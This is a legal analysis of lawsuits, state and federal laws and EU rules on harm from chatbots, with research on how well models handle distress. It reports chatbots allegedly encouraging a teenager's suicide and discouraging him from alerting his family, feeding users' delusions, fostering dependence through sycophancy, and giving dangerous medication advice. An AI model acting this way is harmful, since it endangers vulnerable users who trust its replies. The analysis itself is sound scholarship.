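Disclaimers have helped an AI company win a defamation case, but only after the court had the evidence. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The only person known to have read it was a journalist who had seen the warnings and didn't believe the statement.

Google relied on that ruling when Starbuck sued over its AI's false claims that he had committed sexual assault and taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. She could not yet tell what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were or which readers had seen them. Starbuck also alleged that he had warned Google repeatedly, so the company may have known about the errors.

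People who ask for personal advice are less able to check what they read than that journalist was. The woman taking alprazolam asked the chatbot because she didn't know the answer. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't help her identify which sentence is wrong. A jury might still find her partly at fault for not calling a pharmacist.

A warning in the terms of use protects a company less than a prominent one. Kaley had not read Instagram's terms before opening her accounts, so Meta argued that a warning would have made no difference. Kuhl left the question to the jury because Kaley's expert had called for large, prominent warnings rather than more text in a document that few people open.

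Users can't easily enforce the terms against the company either. The investors in *Bouck* argued that Meta had broken its own rules against fraudulent advertisements. Judge Seeborg read those rules as duties for users and found that Meta had not promised to enforce them. A court could reject a parent's claim based on a chatbot company's ban on self-harm content for the same reason.

### Arbitration

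An arbitration clause moves a dispute from a judge and jury to a private arbitrator, whose hearings are usually closed to the public. A family can still win money, but the public may never see the chat logs, and the decision sets no precedent for other families.

Character Technologies' arbitration clause delayed one child's claims but did not keep them out of court. Two families sued the company in federal court in Marshall, Texas, over its chatbots' alleged effects on their children, and the court put one child's claims on hold for arbitration. The arbitrator then found that the claims fell outside the clause. The family asked the court to resume the case on 1 October 2025, and a magistrate judge had lifted the stay by 21 October, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). The family could then pursue its strict liability and negligence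 claims in court. The decision applied to one child's claims and does not settle whether such clauses bind minors in general.

OpenAI's terms for individual users in the United States have also required arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days. A company that spends long enough defending a case in court can lose its right to arbitrate. OpenAI supported coordinating the ChatGPT cases before one judge, and if it tried to invoke the clause now, the families could argue that it has lost that right.

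Terms can also dictate where a user must sue. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued Elon Musk's company xAI in New York, alleging that its chatbot Grok had created sexual images of her without her consent. xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that she had breached its terms by suing in New York. She called the company's suit "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*). In July a New York judge refused to delay moving her case to Texas. She keeps her claim, but she has to pursue it where the company wants and also defend herself against the company's suit.

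### Which defence could end a case early

Of the three defences, Section 230 would end the most cases early if it applied, because a judge can often rule on it from the complaint alone and it would defeat both negligence and product liability claims. But it is also the defence least likely to cover text that the company's own model composed.

The First Amendment is a greater threat to the families' claims. If a judge held that a chatbot's replies were protected speech and no exception applied, claims about what it wrote could be dismissed before anyone saw the company's records. Claims about missing age checks or parental alerts would have a better chance of surviving. The terms of use mostly narrow a case. A jury can weigh a disclaimer, and an arbitration clause can take an adult user's claim out of court without a ruling on its merits.

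## Can a court find that the advice caused the harm?

A family that gets past these defences still has to prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a Minnesota law journal's website, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on it. Lawyers ask whether chatbot conversations can cause this kind of harm at all (general causation), whether they did so in this person's case (specific causation), and whether the link is close enough for the law to hold the company responsible (legal cause).

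The woman who stopped taking alprazolam has little trouble proving general causation, because doctors have long known that abrupt withdrawal can cause seizures. Hers came four days after her last pill, so she mainly has to show that she stopped because of the chatbot's answer. The parents of someone who died by suicide must first show that talking to a chatbot can make suicide more likely, and nobody has reliably measured whether it does.

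### Tests of what chatbots write

Most of the research examines chatbots' replies without following the people who read them. In a test published in November 2026, Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers in London. They scripted a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and mentions five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In one version the signs all appear in a single message, and in another they are spread across the conversation. Two of the support workers set the minimum response they would expect in each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

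The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models.

| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The models did better than the lowest figures suggest. GPT-5.5 still suggested some support in 71 per cent of the conversations where the signs were spread out, but the support workers usually wanted a firmer response. The researchers also tested the models without the safety software and instructions that companies add to their apps. But a 21-turn test is very short compared with the months of conversation in the lawsuits, and safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows.

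The early lawsuits concern GPT-4o, an older model. Peart and colleagues cite a simulation in which users gave indirect signs of suicidal intent. GPT-4o's replies referred to the risk 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. A family could use both results to argue that a safer design was possible.

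OpenAI could reply that experts disagree about what a good answer is. Its own clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and in another study three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies showed poor agreement. A more basic limit is that all the users in these tests were invented, so the results are evidence about the answers but can't show that bad answers lead to deaths.

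### Studies of people who use chatbots

Several trials have found that chatbots help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot, while the rest waited. Among users diagnosed with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Some of that improvement would have happened without treatment, so the trial needed a waiting group for comparison.

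*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that used GPT-4o itself. The researchers randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. The ChatGPT group improved more than the group given nothing on one of two depression scales, by a little under half a standard deviation. The other measures showed no clear difference. The researchers reported no safety incidents, but only 60 people used ChatGPT, so the result is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 20. They also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, so the trial provides little evidence about users like Joseph Ceccanti, who had been in hospital with psychosis.

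Much of the wider evidence for benefit comes from older kinds of chatbot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants and found a modest benefit for depression and none for anxiety. Eight of those trials used chatbots that choose from prepared replies and so can't improvise a dangerous one. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 users of a newer system designed for mental health and found large average improvements over ten weeks. The study had no comparison group, however, and 57 per cent of participants were in a group that did not respond.

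Studies of dependence point the other way, though few can separate cause from effect. Peart and colleagues describe a four-week trial with 981 people in which those who used an assistant more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. The trial did not assign people an amount of use, so lonely people may have used the assistant more. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, participants who used an assistant designed to be sycophantic were, by the end, almost as willing to take a personal problem to it as to a close friend or relative. This gives some support to the families' theory that sycophancy makes users dependent, but the experiment did not follow anyone into a crisis.

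Users report both benefit and harm. In a British survey of 2,000 adults, 37 per cent had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Among those users, 20 per cent said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis, and 9 per cent said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about AI's dangers and the other for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Dependence was the most common theme, at about 15 per cent. That is weak evidence of how common dependence is, since people without a problem have little reason to post there.

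The evidence is weakest for delusions. Researchers can test whether a model agrees with an invented user's delusion, but they can't ethically assign ill people to a chatbot that agrees with their delusions for months. Courts will probably have to rely on case histories and on psychiatrists' knowledge of how delusions develop.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the Australian Psychological Society estimates that this is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are hard to detect, that its software wrongly flags some harmless ones and that the estimate may change significantly. Peart and colleagues still used the figure in November 2026.

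Most of these people will not die by suicide. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die this way in a year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have told it about their plans. A family therefore can't prove causation just by showing that someone confided in ChatGPT and then died.

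OpenAI can't win a case with this calculation either. It predicts roughly how many users will die by suicide, but it doesn't explain why Adam Raine did. It also doesn't rule out real harm. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1 per cent, about 720 more people would die each year, and nobody would notice the increase in national statistics.

### From a relative risk to a probability

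In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts often use the relative risk, or RR. This is the rate of harm among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among similar people who were not. Suppose that 100 people in a large group would die by suicide without a chatbot, and that 150 die when everyone in the group uses one. The RR is 1.5. Fifty of the 150 deaths are extra, so if nothing else distinguishes the cases, the chance that the chatbot caused any one of them is 50 in 150, or 33 per cent. The general formula is:

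Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

| RR | Deaths, if 100 would occur anyway | Extra deaths | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

A civil claimant must show that causation is more likely than not, so a claimant who relies on statistics alone needs a relative risk (RR) above 2. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, rejected claims that the morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, because the families' experts could not show that it more than doubled the risk. Other courts are more flexible. In 1992 New Jersey's supreme court revived a claim over the death of a man who had worked with asbestos and developed colon cancer. The RR was only about 1.55, but an expert had also ruled out other known causes in his case.

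The formula works only if the chatbot caused the difference in risk. But people who are already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, which would raise the RR even if the chatbot had no effect. The person who died must also have resembled the average person in the study. An RR for everyone who uses ChatGPT for homework would be a poor guide to the risk for a 16-year-old who discussed suicide with it for months.

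The formula also assumes that the chatbot never prevents a death. Suppose it saves 30 of the 100 people who would have died and leads to the deaths of 30 others. The total is still 100, so the RR is 1 and the formula gives a probability of zero, although the chatbot caused 30 per cent of the deaths. The trials and surveys suggest that chatbots help some people and harm others, so this could be a serious error. The formula also misses people who would have died later in the study period but died sooner because of the chatbot.

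Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the relative risk of suicide for chatbot users. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a study would have to follow roughly a million people for a year, half of them non-users, to have a good chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5. Researchers would also need death records linked to companies' chat logs, and a comparison group of non-users who were as distressed as the users. The companies would probably have replaced their models before the study was finished.

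### Would Adam Raine have died anyway?

Courts have decided suicide cases against hospitals for decades without a relative risk estimate. They rely on witnesses, records and psychiatrists who reconstruct the person's last months. In California, the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct need not be the only cause, but the claim normally fails if the same harm would have happened without it.

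A court must therefore decide what to compare the real events with. Knox and colleagues define harm from an AI companion by comparing the user's situation with what it would have been without the companion, and with a more responsibly designed one. In a design case, the better-designed chatbot is the natural comparison. Adam's parents would have to show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had, for example, refused to discuss methods. OpenAI's point that he also found information elsewhere weakens their case. But its point that ChatGPT referred him to help more than 100 times carries less weight, because a safer version would have made those referrals too.

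OpenAI also relies on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, and says he was taking medication that can make them worse. A jury could conclude that his illness would have led to his death anyway. But defendants must take their victims as they find them, so a careless driver who hits a man with brittle bones must pay for all his fractures, even if a healthier man would only have been bruised. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate makes his vulnerability part of its own case. According to the estate's complaint, quoted in The Answer San Diego, ChatGPT created a delusional world he was "more than ready to believe".

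The referrals can help either side. OpenAI can present them as proof that ChatGPT directed Adam to help. His parents can answer that so many referrals plainly show ChatGPT had detected the danger, yet it continued the conversation. It is also unclear how much another referral would have achieved. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88 per cent to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact.

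OpenAI's third argument is that Adam broke its terms. In a filing quoted by PC Gamer, the company says his misuse caused or contributed to the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part". Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for suicide suggests that it had foreseen this misuse. The company's estimate of suicidal conversations also suggests this, though it came out six months after Adam's death.

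The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI has "no explanation for the last hours" of Adam's life, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. The Raines say ChatGPT encouraged him in those hours and offered to write a suicide note. An earlier exchange may be better evidence of causation. The Raines allege that Adam wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. If the chat log confirms this, jurors could link one reply to a lost chance of rescue.

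California allows jurors to divide responsibility among several causes by percentage, so OpenAI could lose the case and still pay less than the full loss.

### When suicide breaks the chain

Even if ChatGPT's replies contributed to a suicide, OpenAI can argue that the person's decision to die was an intervening cause that ended the company's responsibility. Courts traditionally accepted this argument. In 1881 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim against a railway over a passenger who was injured in a collision, became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The court did not regard his suicide as a natural and probable result of the railway's carelessness.

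California recognises exceptions. In 1960 an appeals court said that a defendant can be liable if their carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have controlled it. Someone who intends to cause serious distress, and succeeds, can be liable even for a deliberate suicide. The uncontrollable impulse test helps the families of people who had lost touch with reality, such as Ceccanti. It is harder to meet for parents whose evidence is a log of careful planning, because OpenAI can argue that the planning shows control.

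Another exception covers those whose job includes preventing suicide. In 1968 California's supreme court held that a hospital could be liable when a patient it had admitted after a suicide attempt jumped from a window. Excusing the hospital because of the jump would make little sense, since the hospital was supposed to guard against it. In 1991 Maryland's highest court applied similar reasoning to schools. It let a father sue school counsellors who had heard that his 13-year-old daughter was talking about suicide, questioned her, accepted her denial and never told him. ChatGPT's conversations with Adam resemble that case in some ways, but California's supreme court refused to place such a duty on Kenneth Nally's pastors.

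Many courts now ask more simply whether the suicide was a foreseeable result of what made the conduct careless. Under this test, a passenger's suicide months after a collision is still remote from careless railway work, but a suicide is much closer to the danger when the alleged carelessness was letting a chatbot help a suicidal person plan it. The families have written their complaints with this test in mind. Tech Justice Law Project describes Joshua Enneking's death as one of the "foreseeable consequences of deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale".

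California's law against encouraging suicide could also help some families. A company that broke a law meant to prevent suicide could hardly avoid liability by blaming the suicide. The four families who plead negligence per se can make this argument, but the Raines do not plead that claim.

This problem mostly doesn't arise in medical advice cases. Bowen Wan stopped taking her epilepsy drug to do better in interviews, and nobody suggests that she meant to die. OpenAI can still argue that she would have stopped even without ChatGPT, or that her refusal of a blood test contributed to her death.

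### Whose logs?

The families have one advantage over most people who sue a therapist, because a chat log preserves every message in order, often with the time. Therapists usually write brief notes after a session, and the patient may be the only other person who knows what was said. A psychiatrist can use the log to see whether a user was already planning his death when he first mentioned suicide, and how his messages changed after particular replies.

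*Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that, by the Raines' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. But a reply that recommends a suicide prevention line also adds to ChatGPT's total, so the jury needs to read the messages. A log also omits what the user heard from friends, read elsewhere or thought but never typed.

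The company holds the most complete records. Adam's parents found his conversations on his phone, but they needed OpenAI's data to learn that its software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. A company may also have records of which version of the model wrote each reply, what instructions it was following and how it had performed in tests. Suzanne Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the full history of her son's chats, and a family in that position may have to sue before it knows whether it has a case.

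Once a suit begins, both sides can demand documents through discovery. In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, a family with little money can benefit from records that another family's lawyers obtained. Discovery also exposes the user's chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the Raines' original complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats that needed more context. The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal, which kept them from the public. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed.

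Some logs will no longer exist. OpenAI says it normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. If the woman taking alprazolam deleted her conversation and had her seizure a month later, she might have only her memory of the answer. California jurors may hold it against a company if it deliberately destroys evidence, but routine deletion before anyone complained would not normally count as deliberate destruction. She also could not use the presumptions in new European rules that make proof easier in some difficult cases.

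## What have lawmakers and public enforcers added?

Legislatures can settle some questions that a family would otherwise argue in court, such as whether a company owed a user a duty or whether software is a product. They can also change what each side must prove. Since late 2025, a dozen American states have written specific duties for companies that run chatbots, and the European Union has made some defects easier to prove. State attorneys general have sued under older consumer protection laws, which generally let them win without proving that a chatbot caused anyone's death.

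### California's first companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 2026. A company that runs a companion chatbot must tell users that it is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The company must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish its details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images or messages urging the minor into sexual conduct.

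Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. They do not have to persuade a judge that the company owed them a duty of care or that a chatbot is a product, but they still have to prove that the violation caused their injury.

The act has no rule for counting violations. If a chatbot failed to mention a crisis line in 20 conversations with one teenager, the minimum damages might be $1,000 or $20,000. Either sum is small next to a typical award for a death. The minimum matters more when many people with slight injuries sue together, since 100,000 of them could claim at least $100 million.

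It is also unclear how well the protocol has to work. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, which seems to comply with the referral rule. But the protocol must also aim to prevent harmful content, and a court would have to decide whether a company breaks the law when a sensible protocol fails.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the figures. The figures will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean more users in distress or better detection. Companies do not have to report how many users came to harm.

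### Are general-purpose chatbots covered?

California's definition depends on what a system can do. A companion chatbot gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The act excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, research or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotions.

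ChatGPT fits none of these exclusions, and people do use it for company, so the text probably covers it. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose systems, because so much depends on subjective questions such as whether a user's interactions are "sustained".

OpenAI has a better argument in New York, where an AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. That law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT fits this exclusion. The families' lawyers would answer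 that its memory and displays of empathy match the definition of a companion quite closely.

The New York Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and to refer users to crisis services. Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* reports that the attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law gives bereaved families no new claim, though they might cite a violation as evidence of negligence.

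Peart and colleagues note that the California and New York laws apply only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Neither law covers distress that emerges gradually, which most of the models they tested handled badly. A company could comply with both laws and still offer a chatbot that misses a month of warning signs.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a second law, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses the same definition of a companion chatbot and protects users under 18. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027.

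Companies that let children use their chatbots will have to assess the risks before releasing a new one and reduce those they find. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, flattering a child excessively, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging a child from taking a health or safety worry to an adult. The last rule closely matches the allegation by Adam's parents that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

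One clause requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device built for that purpose. The clause would not have protected Sam Nelson, who was 19, or Bowen Wan, who was 31. The woman taking alprazolam is also an adult, and neither California law addresses the answer she received.

When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the text says it can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. This is weaker than Lecher's report that the company will have to alert parents when its chatbot detects such a threat. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.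 The family should then no longer find that the company has routinely deleted the chat.

A harmed child, or a parent acting for them, can sue for actual damages, but only over violations of the safeguards for children, not over a skipped risk assessment. Financial losses must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

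According to the bill history kept by CalMatters (2026), earlier versions would have required companies to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have let families claim punitive damages, but legislators removed both provisions. A general duty would have covered dangers that legislators had not foreseen, but a family can more easily prove that a company broke a specific rule. The act also preserves existing claims for negligence and defective products.

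Adam's Law could also strengthen those claims. A family could prove negligence per se by showing that a company failed to take reasonable measures, without having to show that anyone deliberately encouraged a suicide. The law won't help families already in court, because their losses came before it.

Adam's Law repeals the earlier act's rules for users known to be minors, including the three-hour reminders. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement rules don't begin until July 2027, so companies may not have to follow either set for the first six months of that year.

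### What New York took out of its bill

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), a January bill, would have shifted the burden of proof on causation, the hardest part of a suicide case. If a user harmed themselves after a chatbot had encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Anyone injured could have sought punitive damages and sued the individuals who controlled the company's compliance, so an executive might have been personally liable.

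The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that private suits with punitive damages would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". The New York State Assembly's *A. 10379--B* (2026) no longer included the private suits or the presumption, and only the attorney general could enforce it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 28 October. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

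The law bans 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors, such as pretending to be human or encouraging self-harm. The January draft would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. Because the law forbids chatbots from saying certain things, it is more exposed to a free speech challenge than a rule requiring them to show a crisis line.

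One of the bans could make children less safe by preventing a chatbot from using anything a minor said about their health more than twelve hours earlier. That is how Fox Rothschild, a law firm, summarised the version passed by both houses. If a boy mentions on Monday that he has stopped eating and on Thursday that he is giving away his things, the chatbot would have to respond to Thursday's message without considering Monday's. California's limits on memory avoid this problem by exempting information needed to keep the child safe.

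### The other states

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). LaCasse counts 12 by July, with Hawaii the latest. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Many more proposals are pending or have failed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills in 37 states.

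Oregon and Washington both passed companion chatbot laws in March that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's definition of a companion chatbot is about as broad as California's, while Oregon's depends on how the chatbot behaves and has more exclusions (the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*). Washington's law is therefore more likely than Oregon's to cover a general-purpose chatbot.

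Oregon and Washington both allow private suits. Oregon offers statutory damages, a sum fixed by law that plaintiffs can claim without proving the size of their loss, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington uses its general consumer protection act, which lets a judge increase an award to as much as three times the actual damages, subject to a $25,000 cap, according to an article on Mondaq. But Washington's supreme court held in 2009 that this act compensates harm to business or property, not personal injuries, so a family whose child died would probably still need an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

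| Law | In force | Whom it protects | Who can sue | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | November 2025 | All users | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | January 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Individuals | Statutory damages |
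| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2027 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Individuals and the attorney general | Actual losses, with a capped increase |
| New York, minors' law | January 2027 | Under-18s | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| California, Adam's Law | Mostly July 2027 | Under-18s | Harmed children, parents acting for them, public prosecutors | Actual damages; penalties of up to $15,000 per child |

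These laws are separate from the ones on AI therapy and on chatbots that pose as professionals.

### Bills in Congress

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm from defective design or inadequate warnings. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. Companies could not use their contract terms to escape liability, and states could keep stronger protections. A law like this would have settled whether ChatGPT is a product or a service for the families suing OpenAI, but they would still have had to prove causation.

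The GUARD Act, which Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a month later, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to check ages. It would also make it a crime, punishable by fines of up to $100,000, to offer a chatbot while knowing or recklessly disregarding that it encourages suicide. Recklessness is much easier to prove than the deliberate encouragement that California's criminal law requires. Neither bill is known to have become law by early December 2026.

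In September 2026, senators were negotiating a broader AI bill that could let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators call this a duty of care, but unlike the duty in a negligence suit, it would make companies answer to a government department. Injured users could not sue over a breach unless Congress also gave them that right.

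The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A broad override could eliminate Adam's Law and the private suits in Oregon and Washington without replacing them. A narrow one might preserve child safety laws and ordinary negligence claims. President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a national law to override state AI rules but made an exception for child safety. A House Democrat has circulated a separate draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

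### The states' own lawsuits

Kentucky sued Character Technologies under consumer protection law in January 2026, accusing it of marketing a dangerous product to children. Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that these eight states share lawyers and that their complaints share long passages, but each state filed in its own courts. Courts in nine states, including Florida, may now rule on much the same claims.

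The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also dispute its claim that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable. Their examples of harm include help with suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states' suits are therefore broader than the chatbot statutes, which offer almost nothing to an adult who received a bad answer about medication or money.

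To prove deception, the attorney general in most states must show that what a company told its customers was likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something that mattered to them. To win penalties or an order to stop, the state usually doesn't have to show that any particular person believed the statement or was harmed.

Evidence about chatbots in general, which is most of what researchers have produced, is more useful to a state suing over misleading advertising than to a family suing over a death. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers, but its own tests find dangerous replies in 5 per cent of conversations about self-harm (an invented figure). That figure would be direct evidence that the advertisement was misleading. It would prove much less in a suit over one boy's death, because his parents would have to show that he received such a reply and that it contributed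 to his death.

A state also avoids several defences that a company can raise against a family. Section 230 does not cover a company's own advertising, the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, and an arbitration clause does not bind an attorney general. Penalties can also add up quickly. Arizona's consumer fraud law, for example, allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

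OpenAI replied that it has built strong, age-appropriate protections and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It can also argue that "safe" is a matter of degree and that it published warnings about its models' limits.

The states also cite more concrete evidence: the company's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and ratings that presented the app as suitable for children of 12 or 13. The pledge is easy to check, but few parents can have had it in mind when they let a child use ChatGPT. The age ratings look like stronger evidence because parents rely on them to make that decision.

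The states also claim that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count over the testing of autonomous agents. Neither claim requires proof that a chatbot's advice hurt anyone.

Deception claims have drawbacks. Penalties normally go to the state rather than to the harmed family. A court can order a company to repay its customers, but people who used a free chatbot have no payments to recover. A company can also reduce its exposure by promising less, without making the chatbot any safer.

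### Easier proof in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems that people use for free. A manufacturer is liable for death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, and its terms of use can't exclude that liability. A person could therefore bring a claim over a psychosis caused by a chatbot, even without physical injury. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost through bad legal or tax advice.

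The directive makes defects and causation easier to prove. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.

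A further presumption applies when a defect or causal link is excessively difficult to prove because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

If the woman taking alprazolam lived in Lyon, the new disclosure rule would help her most, because claimants in much of Europe have had far weaker rights than American plaintiffs to demand documents before trial. She could seek the company's test results on questions about sedatives. EU data protection law would already let her request a copy of her conversations if the company still had them. DeVerna and colleagues recommend that users everywhere have a right to access their health conversations with AI.

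She would still have trouble basing a claim on the chatbot's words, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper column on treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The woman's lawyers would have to argue that her complaint is about software that generates dangerous answers, much as Judge Conway separated an app's design from its ideas. No European court is known to have decided whether that argument works for a chatbot.

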